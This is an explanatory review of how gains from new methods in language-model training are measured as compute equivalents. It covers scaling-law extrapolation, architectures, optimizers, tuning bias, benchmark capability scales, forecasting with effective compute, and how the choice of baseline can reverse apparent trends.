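The ratio can also measure wasted compute. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on text in which 10% of the tokens came from repeated documents. Within each comparison, they kept the compute and the 10% share fixed and varied only whether the repeated tokens came from many documents repeated a few times or a few documents repeated many times.

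Loss was highest in between, at about 1,400 repeats for the smallest model and 155 for the largest. The worst settings raised the loss by 1.0% to 4.2%, with a median of 3.1%. To convert this into compute, Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve to six runs without repetition:

L = 2.365 + 664,700 ÷ C^0.317

By this curve, the 344-million-parameter model has a reducible loss of 0.564 without repetition. The worst repetition raised it to about 0.640. The ratio of compute at equal loss is therefore (0.564 ÷ 0.640)^(1/0.317) = 0.67, which means the model did no better than one trained with 67% of the compute and no repetition.

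That figure applies only to the largest model. For the smaller models, the worst settings wasted 19% to 26% of the compute, although they could raise the loss by more. By the fitted curve, repetition raised the smallest model's loss by about 0.17 nats and wasted 19% of its compute, while it raised the largest model's loss by only 0.08 nats and wasted 33%. The smallest model was at an early, steep part of the curve, where reducing the loss by 0.17 nats takes relatively little extra compute.

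The curve has three constants but is fitted to only six points, and a 1% error in the reducible loss changes the ratio by about 3%. Chudnovsky and colleagues report that leaving out any one run doesn't overturn the result for the largest model, but they treat the exact percentages as estimates. Their curve implies that the smaller models are farther from the irreducible loss, E, with the smallest 2.4 nats above it. This contradicts their suggestion that the smaller models' figures are less certain because those models are closer to E.

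### Why a gain can grow with compute

So far, the old and new methods have shared the same exponent g. If they have different exponents, the gain changes with scale. Let the old method's reducible loss be K₁/C^g₁ and the new method's K₂/C^g₂, with the same E for both. Setting the two equal and solving for the new method's compute gives

gain = (K₁ ÷ K₂)^(1/g₂) × C^(1 − g₁/g₂)

where C is the old method's compute. If g₁ and g₂ are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If g₂ is larger, the gain grows without limit. With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1.9, so a gain of only 1.5 at 10¹⁷ FLOP would become about 37 at 10²². This is a scale-dependent gain.

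The gain from a better division of compute between parameters and training text can also depend on scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute to make models larger. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase parameters and text about equally. To calculate the gain from this change, Gundlach and colleagues assume that the later scaling law is correct and use it to compute the loss of a model built by the earlier rule. The table gives the results of their method with both sets of constants.

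| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters by the 2020 rule | Best number of parameters (refit) | Gain, printed constants | Gain, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.27 billion | 0.26 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 0.85 billion | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10²² | 41 billion | 9 billion | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion | 96 billion | 18 | 7.8 |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the two recommendations are nearly the same, so an experiment at that scale would show no benefit from switching. At larger scales, the old rule produces models far too big for the amount of text they are trained on. The choice of constants changes the last row by more than a factor of two. The calculation also does not show how much developers actually gained, because it is unclear which rule many of them followed.

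### LSTMs against transformers

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether real changes in architecture behave like this by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older architecture that processes text one token at a time and updates an internal memory. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They trained every model on C4 with the same tokenizer, on 40 tokens per parameter.

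A third group, called retro transformers, used older versions of four components: the activation function, the normalization, the way the model represents word order, and the learning-rate schedule. The paper set E to 1.9 for all three groups and fitted the reducible loss.

| Models | Fitted exponent g |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. Both losses are high, and the models that reached them were very small, but the gain still more than tripled between them. The compute-equivalent gain between two architectures can therefore depend on the loss at which it is measured.

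Neither the newer components nor the choice of optimizer made much difference to the exponent. An optimizer is the rule for adjusting the parameters after each batch of text, and the two compared were AdamW, the usual one for language models, and the simpler SGD. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the benefits of these changes are about the same at every scale. This may be slightly too strong for the newer components. If the difference between exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 is real, the gain from these components would grow by a factor of about 1.6 as compute increased by five orders of magnitude.

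### Gains that do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether improvements can be measured separately and the results multiplied. They replaced one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which is a reducible loss of 3.4.

Most single changes reduced the compute needed to reach the same loss by less than a factor of 2. The modern activation function gave a gain of 1.17, and the modern representation of word order gave 1.44. Applying normalization before each layer's main computation instead of after it gave 1.87, and using AdamW instead of SGD gave 1.67. The learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%.

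Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives a predicted total gain of 21.7, but the measured gain of the modern transformer over the LSTM was the 7.9 reported above. For the changes made since the first transformers, multiplying the gains gives a predicted gain of 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33.

A likely explanation is that the parts of a modern model suit one another. Putting an old component into a modern model can then do more harm than it did in its original setting, which makes the modern version of the component look better than it is. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the measured totals of 7.9 and 1.33 come from fitted curves, while the individual training runs give 5.9 and 2.7. With the figures from the individual runs, the newer components fall only modestly short of their predicted total.

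### Extrapolating to the models of 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by the 2020 rule | 352 |
| From the 2020 rule to the 2022 rule | 3.7 |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts models | 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

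The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues' estimate for the same period was higher, at a factor of 22,000. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have had the same effect as only about 20 times the compute, less than the improvement in hardware. If so, developers with large budgets have benefited far more from new methods than those with small budgets.

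The total of 3,360 is an extrapolation. By the 6ND formula, the largest transformer in the experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves have to hold over a further factor of about 60,000 in compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents. If the curves still agreed with the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a 25% smaller gap would give a total of 485 and a 25% larger gap would give 35,860. The total changed much less when they set E anywhere from 1.6 to 2.2 and refitted all the curves.

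Tuning is a more serious concern than curve fitting. For each architecture, Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at 11 sizes, using 5% of the recommended amount of text, then fitted a rule for choosing the learning rate. Most other settings came from earlier work. The transformer exponent agrees with an independent estimate of 0.092 to 0.106 that used the same tokenizer. There is much less research on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that a wider search might have found settings that make LSTMs scale better. In that case, the true gain from transformers would grow more slowly than estimated.

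However, the gap might be wider on longer text. All the models in these experiments were trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues attributed the better scaling of transformers to their use of long contexts. The evidence that transformers have a scale-dependent advantage over LSTMs is good, but the size of that advantage at 10²² FLOP is known only to within about a factor of ten in either direction.

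### The rate of progress depends on the reference method

Scale-dependent gains also make progress per year hard to measure, because the rate depends on the baseline. Suppose a series of mixture-of-experts transformers shares one design but uses more compute every year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the series' compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs trained to the same loss grows by about 63% a year, while its gain over dense transformers stays at 2.

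Nobody invents a new method during this series. The gain over LSTMs grows because each year's model is compared with a larger hypothetical LSTM, and the disadvantage of LSTMs increases with size. A high rate of progress measured against an old method is therefore not evidence that current methods are improving. A report of such a rate needs to state the reference method and the amount of compute.

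The 0% figure depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts models have a constant gain of 2 over dense ones. Gundlach and colleagues took this from earlier studies without testing it. More recent experiments suggest that this gain grows too.

### Mixture-of-experts models

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines efficiency leverage as the compute a dense model needs divided by the compute a mixture-of-experts model needs to reach the same loss. This is a compute-equivalent gain under another name. The team, at Ant Group, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. In their experiments, which ranged from about 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, efficiency leverage rose as the share of active experts fell. It also rose with compute for every design they tested.

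They fitted a formula to these results and used it to predict a gain of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP for a model with about 3% of its experts active. To test the prediction, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. The dense model used about seven times as much compute, but the mixture-of-experts model finished with a slightly lower training loss and slightly better task scores. This supports the extrapolation, though how fast the gain grows remains uncertain because they tested only one pair of models.

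Tian and colleagues fitted loss as a pure power of compute, without a term E for irreducible loss. That is a questionable choice for extrapolation, but it probably did not create the trend of the mixture-of-experts advantage growing with scale. If both kinds of model had the same exponent and the same E, the mixture-of-experts model would be closer to E at any given compute, so its total loss would fall by a smaller percentage with each tenfold increase in compute. A fit without E would then make its curve look flatter, and its advantage would seem to shrink with scale.

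The sevenfold compute saving was measured at equal loss. Nakamura and colleagues found that, among mixture-of-experts models with equal loss, those with less active computation were worse at math word problems. The saving at equal math ability may therefore be smaller.

### Models that grow during training

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, looked for changes to dense transformers that improve the exponent. Most earlier studies had found that architecture affects only the constant K. Their most successful method, like MIDAS, adds layers during training.

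They worked out the best division of compute and the best settings separately for each architecture, which makes it less likely that a badly tuned baseline caused the result. At 10²⁰ FLOP, three changes gave the following gains over a standard transformer:

| Change | Gain at 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Adding layers during training | 1.55 |
| Reusing the same layers more times as training proceeds | 1.36 |
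| Normalizing between blocks and adding back the output of an early block | 1.25 |

All three gains increased with compute. To check their fit, Chen and colleagues trained a growing model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the largest compute in the fit. Its loss matched the predicted curve, which implies a gain of 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. They also project a gain of 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP, but this projection is much less certain because it assumes more than 8,000 times the compute of their largest run.

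The gain also depends heavily on the reference model. The same 7.4-billion-parameter model matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about 20 times less compute, but its gain over a standard transformer trained in the same way was only 1.8. Most of the 20-fold reduction must therefore come from other things that have changed since 2020, such as the training text.

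### Optimizers and two definitions of speedup

Reported speedups from new optimizers have often shrunk under closer examination. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo et al., 2026) notes that early reports claimed speedups of 2 to 3 times over AdamW for some of them. Later benchmarking studies tuned AdamW more carefully and found that the advantage of several new optimizers diminished at scale.

Estimates still differ for Muon, the best-known alternative to AdamW. Chen and colleagues cite work that found a gain of 1.4 at every scale when researchers adjusted Muon's settings correctly for each model size. Gong and colleagues measured a gain of about 1.2 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

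The ARO optimizer's speedup over AdamW shows no clear decline with model size. It was about 1.3 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 1.36 for a mixture-of-experts model with 2 billion total parameters, and 1.32 for a dense model with 8 billion. The last comparison is less reliable because Gong and colleagues took AdamW's settings from a published model, as tuning them at that size would have required too much compute. The amount of training text also differed between the three models.

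These figures do not use the definition of compute-equivalent gain given above. Gong and colleagues distinguish two measures:

- **Step speedup in matched runs.** Both optimizers train for the same number of steps on the same learning-rate schedule. If AdamW has a certain loss at step 10,000 and the new optimizer first reached that loss at step 8,000, the speedup is 1.25.
- **Compute to a target loss.** Researchers fit a curve of loss against compute for each optimizer and divide the compute that one needs for a given loss by the compute that the other needs.

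The first measure counts steps, and a new optimizer may require more computation per step. For the 8-billion-parameter model, ARO processed text 3% more slowly than AdamW, so a step speedup of 1.32 is a speedup of about 1.28 in time. The step speedup also varies during a run. In the two larger models, it was about 1.5 after a quarter of the training, fell until about the three-quarter point, and then partly recovered. A comparison that stopped after the first quarter would have shown a much larger advantage.

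Step speedup measured at the end of a matched run probably understates the gain, because the new optimizer reaches AdamW's final loss while its learning rate is still fairly high. A shorter run with a learning rate schedule that ended at that step would reach a lower loss.

Measuring the compute to a target loss avoids this problem only if the learning-rate schedules are comparable. Gong and colleagues warn that researchers often let the new optimizer finish lowering its learning rate earlier than AdamW, which exaggerates the speedup because lowering the learning rate reduces the loss. They used this measure to compare ARO with Muon on four models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Muon needed 1.1 to 1.15 times as much compute as ARO to reach the same loss, and the ratio was larger at lower losses. They did not extrapolate beyond the losses they had measured.

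### How poor tuning distorts the trend

How well researchers tuned the small models can affect whether a gain seems to grow or shrink with size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues trained models with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings gave a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best for that size, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters.

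With four random tries, a researcher would therefore have a 28% chance of getting that close for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. The smaller model would need 16 tries for the same 73% chance. Fewer settings also matter as models grow. Lourie and colleagues estimate that only about one matters in the larger models, so a researcher who gets that one right, such as the learning rate, may gain little from tuning the others.

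Lourie and colleagues do not examine compute-equivalent gains, but their result implies that tuning a new method more carefully than the old one can make its gain seem to shrink with scale. Suppose that a new method has a true gain of 1.3 at every size, and that its developers tune it carefully but use default settings for the old method. The defaults might raise a small model's reducible loss from 0.500 to 0.530 and a large model's from 0.200 to 0.202. With g = 0.15, the old method then seems to need 1.47 times as much compute as it really does at the small size and 1.07 times as much at the large size. The apparent gain is therefore 1.9 for the small model and 1.4 for the large one, although the true gain is 1.3 for both.

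This is a plausible reason why some optimizer speedups shrink with size, and why they also shrink when someone else tunes AdamW. The opposite error is also possible. If researchers know how to tune the old method better than the new one, the new method will look weaker than it is in small models, and its gain will seem to grow with size.

Extrapolating far is unsafe even with good tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted separate scaling laws to different random samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss, E, varied greatly. Far enough from the data, comparing two methods amounts to comparing their estimates of E. If the new method's estimate is lower, the estimated gain is infinite at any loss between the two estimates, because the old method's fitted curve never gets that low.

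Their comparison of two transformer designs shows how the way E is estimated can reverse a conclusion. One design normalizes before each layer's main computation (pre-norm) and the other normalizes after it (post-norm). Pre-norm had the better scaling law across the sizes they trained. In the extrapolation, post-norm eventually overtook it when they estimated E separately for each design, but not when they required both designs to have the same E. The shared value is easier to defend if both designs predict the same text, since E is supposed to reflect how unpredictable the text is. Sharing E also helps to explain why changing its value made so little difference to the LSTM comparison, where all the models had the same E.

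Tuning small models thoroughly takes relatively little compute. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million, if the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size. A study that trains a billion-parameter model to show how a gain changes with scale therefore has enough compute to tune both methods at the small sizes, where poor settings distort the trend most.

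## Reporting progress between released models

Outsiders can rarely compare commercial models at equal loss. Most developers keep the loss, training text and amount of training compute secret, and models from different companies usually have different tokenizers. Even a published pretraining loss would be a limited guide to a released model's capabilities, because developers train the model further before release, and many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Both can raise task scores without a matching drop in pretraining loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many benchmarks into one scale and found that every model that set a new record on it from late 2024 onwards was a reasoning model.

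Researchers who want to measure progress between released models work from public information, such as losses in old papers, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. Their estimates of how fast methods improve range from a factor of about 3 to about 60 per year, partly because the estimates measure different things.

### A regression on published losses

The factor of 22,000 that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Ho and colleagues collected published losses on three standard texts for models from 2012 to 2023. About 230 models had all the necessary information. For their main analysis, they kept at most three models from any one paper, which left around 180.

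Their regression adds the date to the usual scaling law:

L = A/(N × e^(pY))^α + B/(D × e^(qY))^β

Y is the number of years since a reference date. The formula treats a newer model as if it had more parameters and training text than it does, by factors that grow at the yearly rates p and q. Since compute is proportional to N × D, better methods have the same effect as compute that grows at the yearly rate p + q and so doubles every ln 2 ÷ (p + q) years.

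Across all versions of the regression tried, the median doubling time was 7.5 months, or a gain of about 3 times a year. At that pace, the gain over the nine years from 2014 to 2023 is 2^(108 ÷ 7.5), or about 22,000 times.

That total is an extrapolation, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues point out that even a 10,000-fold gain appears nowhere in their data. It also depends heavily on the doubling time. The 6.1-month doubling time from their preferred regression would give a gain of about 210,000-fold over the same nine years, while the slow end of their 95% interval, 22.5 months, would give only 28-fold.

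### Whitfill's objection

The regression assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some developers have better methods than others and probably take this into account when they decide how much compute to use.

The direction of the resulting error depends on how much text developers with better methods choose to use. If they use more than other developers, the regression attributes part of the improvement to text and underestimates progress in methods. If they use less, because they don't need more to stay ahead, the regression underestimates the value of text and overestimates progress in methods. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible.

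To see how large the error could be, he simulated data with a true rate of progress of 45% a year, using the real dates and dataset sizes. The regression gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of text was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that the exact numbers depend on how much he assumed methods vary.

Some evidence suggests that the original estimate is too high. Controlled experiments, which keep the method fixed, put the exponent β at about 0.37, but the regression put it at about 0.04. The regression calculates q by dividing the yearly effect of better methods by β, so if β is the only error, the regression's estimate overstates progress by a factor of about nine. Whitfill calls this a first pass and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

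One such reason is that the regressions generally leave out the irreducible loss, E. Without it, a fit needs much smaller exponents to describe losses that level off. Under the refitted scaling law, for example, 1% more text lowers the total loss of the 1-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens by only 0.014%, although β is 0.37. Leaving out E would also shrink the estimated yearly effect of better methods, so the ratio between that effect and the exponents could stay about the same. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues report that including E made little difference to their doubling times. The factor of nine is therefore probably an upper estimate of the error from this source, but more data of the same kind would not remove the selection problem.

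### Stating capability as compute in a reference family

Few newer models have published losses on the same text, but many have published benchmark scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) introduces a way to convert these scores into compute.

In one study of 77 models from 21 families, models that did well on one of eight benchmarks tended to do well on the others, so a single weighted average of the scores captured nearly 80% of the variation. Three such averages together captured about 97%. Within each family, that single average rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

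The lines for different families had different slopes and heights, which Ruan and colleagues interpret as differences in how efficiently each family turns compute into capability. They chose Llama 2 as the reference and asked how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match another model's scores. If the reference line is

capability = w × log₁₀(C) + v

then the equivalent compute is

log₁₀(C) = (capability − v) ÷ w

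With C in units of 10²¹ FLOP, the published line for Llama 2's main average has w = 0.52 and v = −0.92, and the line for Qwen1.5 has w = 0.43 and v = −0.52. A Qwen1.5 model trained with 10²³ FLOP would have a capability of 0.43 × 2 − 0.52 = 0.34. A Llama 2 model would need about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP to match it, so Qwen1.5 has a compute-equivalent gain of 2.6. For a Qwen1.5 model trained with 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, the gain falls to 2.2 because the Llama 2 line is steeper.

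The conversion is unreliable outside the compute range of the reference family. The line for OPT has a slope of 0.13 and a height of −0.41. An OPT model trained with 10²³ FLOP therefore matches a Llama 2 model trained with about a third as much compute, which is believable for an older family. But at 10²¹ FLOP, the same formula makes OPT look more than nine times as efficient as Llama 2. The smallest Llama 2 model used nearly 10²³ FLOP, so this compares OPT with a hypothetical Llama 2 model trained with far less compute than any real one.

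### Capability density

A similar conversion uses parameters instead of compute. Xiao and colleagues (2025) define capability density as

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same performance ÷ actual parameters

A 2-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Density is useful to anyone who has to fit a model onto a phone or pay for each token it generates, since the number of parameters largely determines how much memory a model needs and how much it costs to run.

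Density is a poor measure of progress in training methods, because training a small model for longer also increases it. Suppose the reference models follow the refitted scaling law and are trained on a trillion tokens. A 1-billion-parameter model trained in the same way has a density of 1. If its developer uses the same method but trains it on 10 trillion tokens, which takes ten times as much compute, its loss falls to that of a 1.5-billion-parameter reference model and its density rises to 1.5.

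### A joint scale for benchmarks

A benchmark stops being informative once the best models approach 100%, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−s × (M − H)))

M is the model's capability, H is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. M, H and s are chosen to best reproduce all the scores together, so two models can be compared even if they were never run on the same benchmark. The capability scale has no natural units. GPT-4 is at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

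To separate better methods from more compute, they used a second formula:

M = k × ln(C) + b

The slope, k, is the capability that a model gains when its developer uses more compute with the same method. The intercept, b, is the quality of the method, since a higher b means more capability from the same compute. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, on the assumption that all four models in each generation had the same training recipe. The average was 0.168. They then calculated b for each model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Dividing by the slope converts this into compute:

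yearly gain = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k, which differed between the Llama generations.

| Generation used for the slope | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 |

A lower slope raises the estimate because it attributes less of the growth in capability to compute and more to b, and because it makes each unit of b equivalent to a larger factor of compute. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates range from 1× to 50× a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

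The same uncertainty affects any comparison between two models. The gap of 1.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is equivalent to about 500 times the compute with the average slope, 190 times with the Llama 2 slope and 6,300 times with the Llama 3.1 slope. A capability gap may therefore be well established even when the equivalent difference in compute is almost unknown.

A single capability score also hides differences between skills. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a test of software engineering and worse on one involving images. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the same method to newer data. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the model led on math benchmarks but not on software engineering.

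### Catching up and moving ahead

Yearly estimates differ partly because of the slope and partly because progress can mean either reaching an old level of capability with fewer resources or improving the methods behind the best models. These can happen at different rates.

The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates the first rate, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model, at a factor of 16 to 60. A commenter objects that the result depends largely on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Both are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could match them with far less.

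Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model when the best available methods would have needed only 10²⁵. A year later, a more efficient developer reaches the same capability with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute used to reach that capability fell by a factor of 50. Improvement in the best methods accounts for a factor of 5, and the first developer's inefficiency accounts for the other factor of 10.

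Distillation, in which a later developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, can further exaggerate the rate of progress. The small model's training compute doesn't include the compute used for the large model. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their efficiency estimates for this reason.

| Yearly gain | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Compute needed for a given loss on old standard texts |
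| About 6 (range 1 to 50) | Ho, Denain and colleagues | Quality of the methods behind the most capable models |
| About 9 (range 3 to 40) | Ho, Denain and colleagues | Quality of the most efficient methods at each date |
| 16 to 60 | *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | Compute needed to match an earlier model |

The third row is higher than the second because the most capable model at a given time is often not built with the most efficient method. Its developer may have used more compute instead.

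Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures, all between 3 and 4 times a year: a regression by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues; a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; and a calculation from the falling prices of open models. The price of using a model and the compute needed to train one could fall at the same rate by coincidence, so these figures do little to confirm one another. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

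### Effective compute in forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress often combine better methods and more compute into one number, called effective compute:

effective compute = A × T

Effective compute is the product of A, the efficiency of the methods relative to a starting date, and T, the actual training compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues multiplied their 22,000-fold gain from methods by a roughly millionfold growth in training compute to get a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute since 2014.

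In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use this product to study whether AI systems could speed up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or compute. They need to know how much a better method raises capability, which is hard to measure. If capability depends only on A × T, tripling A has the same effect as tripling T, so they can use the measured effect of compute instead. Multiplying compute by e, or about 2.7, adds roughly 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

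With this figure, they calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point raised research productivity by 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since early 2025, based on a survey of Anthropic staff that probably overstates the benefit. They conclude that the feedback is currently too weak to sustain acceleration but is getting stronger.

The substitution of T for A fails if gains depend on scale, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. If better methods raise capability only half as much as an equal increase in compute, the threshold in their calculation doubles to about 31%. To show how different the outlook could be, they offer an extreme alternative:

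capability = min(A, T) × T

In this formula, better methods help only while there is enough compute to use them. The table compares this formula with the usual product for made-up values.

| Efficiency A | Compute T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The two formulas agree in the first and last rows, where methods and compute grow together, as they have in the past, but disagree in the second row, where only methods improve. Historical data from a period of rapid growth in compute may therefore not show which formula is right, although the two make opposite predictions about what would happen if that growth stopped.

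Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a related mistake. When a single method's advantage widens as compute grows, an observer can misread this as a series of new discoveries. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, for example, the advantage of transformers over LSTMs widened with compute.

Cunningham and colleagues consider that study conclusive evidence against the simple product. That may be too strong, since the study's largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, but there is now enough evidence of scale dependence that a forecast should not ignore it. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest why scale dependence might matter less in future. Developers may have looked for methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they might look for and find methods that make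 better use of small training runs.

### Better data and the fixed-loss yardstick

Better training text may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), although he saw signs that architectures and optimizers were starting to contribute more. Patel and Han tested the idea with small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026).

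They took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had recommended, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and collections, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and the same tokenizer, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

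At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest was equivalent to using 12.0 times the compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest, 3.7 times. The measured gain from changing both was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Multiplying the separate gains gives 44 times, which would overstate the total by a factor of about three. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, but effects that add up in benchmark points need not multiply in compute.

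Data may not make the larger contribution in commercial models. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have less capacity to waste on poor text. Large models need so much text that strict filtering would force developers to repeat what remained. Many improvements to architecture also make large training runs possible or stable, which an experiment with small models cannot detect. The study also covers only pretraining, but much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning afterwards.

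Even so, the result is a problem for any measure of progress at fixed loss. Patel and Han could not use loss on a fixed text, because each model would have had an advantage on text that resembled its own training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that training text changes the relation between loss and task scores more than any other part of the training recipe they tested. If developers find text that teaches models to answer exam questions, task scores may rise a lot while loss on the old standard texts hardly changes. The regression by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues would then miss most of the improvement.

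Benchmark scores avoid this problem but depend on the choice of benchmarks. In the experiment, training on the Pile led to much worse scores than training on the older OpenWebText, probably because the Pile's patents, computer code and medical papers did little to help models answer general multiple-choice questions. Programming and medical tests might have reversed that ranking.

### How the baseline can reverse a trend

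A study of agent software shows how much a claim about gains and model size can depend on the baseline. A harness is the program around a language model that writes its prompts, carries out its actions and decides when a task is finished. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran five harnesses on 18 tasks with four models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. Their own harness, Mingbird, had the highest average score at every model size.

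Whether a better harness matters less for larger models depends on how one measures its advantage. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model size | Mingbird's lead over the best rival | Mingbird's lead over goose | Best harness minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 0.461 | 0.523 | 0.653 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.246 | 0.246 | 0.601 |
| 3.7 billion | −0.061 | 0.482 | 0.791 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.071 | 0.262 | 0.782 |

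The table uses only the 15 tasks with usable results for every harness and size, which is why Mingbird trails slightly in one row although it led on its full set of tasks. Its lead over the best rival clearly shrinks with size, by 0.59 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Taken alone, this suggests that good software matters less for larger models. The gap between the best and worst harness suggests the opposite, since it rises by 0.20 over the same range, but its 95% interval runs from −0.08 to 0.48 and so includes zero.

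Mingbird's lead over the best rival shrinks as the models get larger because one rival, pi, improves faster than Mingbird, which had much less room to improve. On the full set of tasks, pi's average score rises from 0.172 with the smallest model to 0.893 with the largest, while Mingbird's rises from 0.664 to 0.968. Mingbird's lead over goose, another rival, shows no clear trend across the four sizes. The gap between the best and worst harness is also distorted, because the worst harness at most sizes requires a reply format that the small models rarely get right. Mingbird and goose both get perfect scores on several tasks, so those tasks cannot show a difference between them. Wang and Huang conclude that they cannot determine the trend from their four sizes. The 3.7-billion-parameter model also comes from a different family than the others.

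The same difficulty applies to claims of progress in commercial models, because a developer usually compares a new model with the best rival at the time. The choice of harness also affects comparisons between models. With the Mingbird harness, the 0.75-billion-parameter model first scored 0.664, then 0.43 to 0.50 when Wang and Huang repeated the runs. With the weakest harness, the 4.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.150. Someone who tested each model in a different harness could conclude that the smaller one was more capable.

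### What a report of progress should state

- The reference model or method, which should stay the same at every size. Mingbird's lead shrank clearly with size when measured against the best rival at each size, but showed no clear trend against goose.
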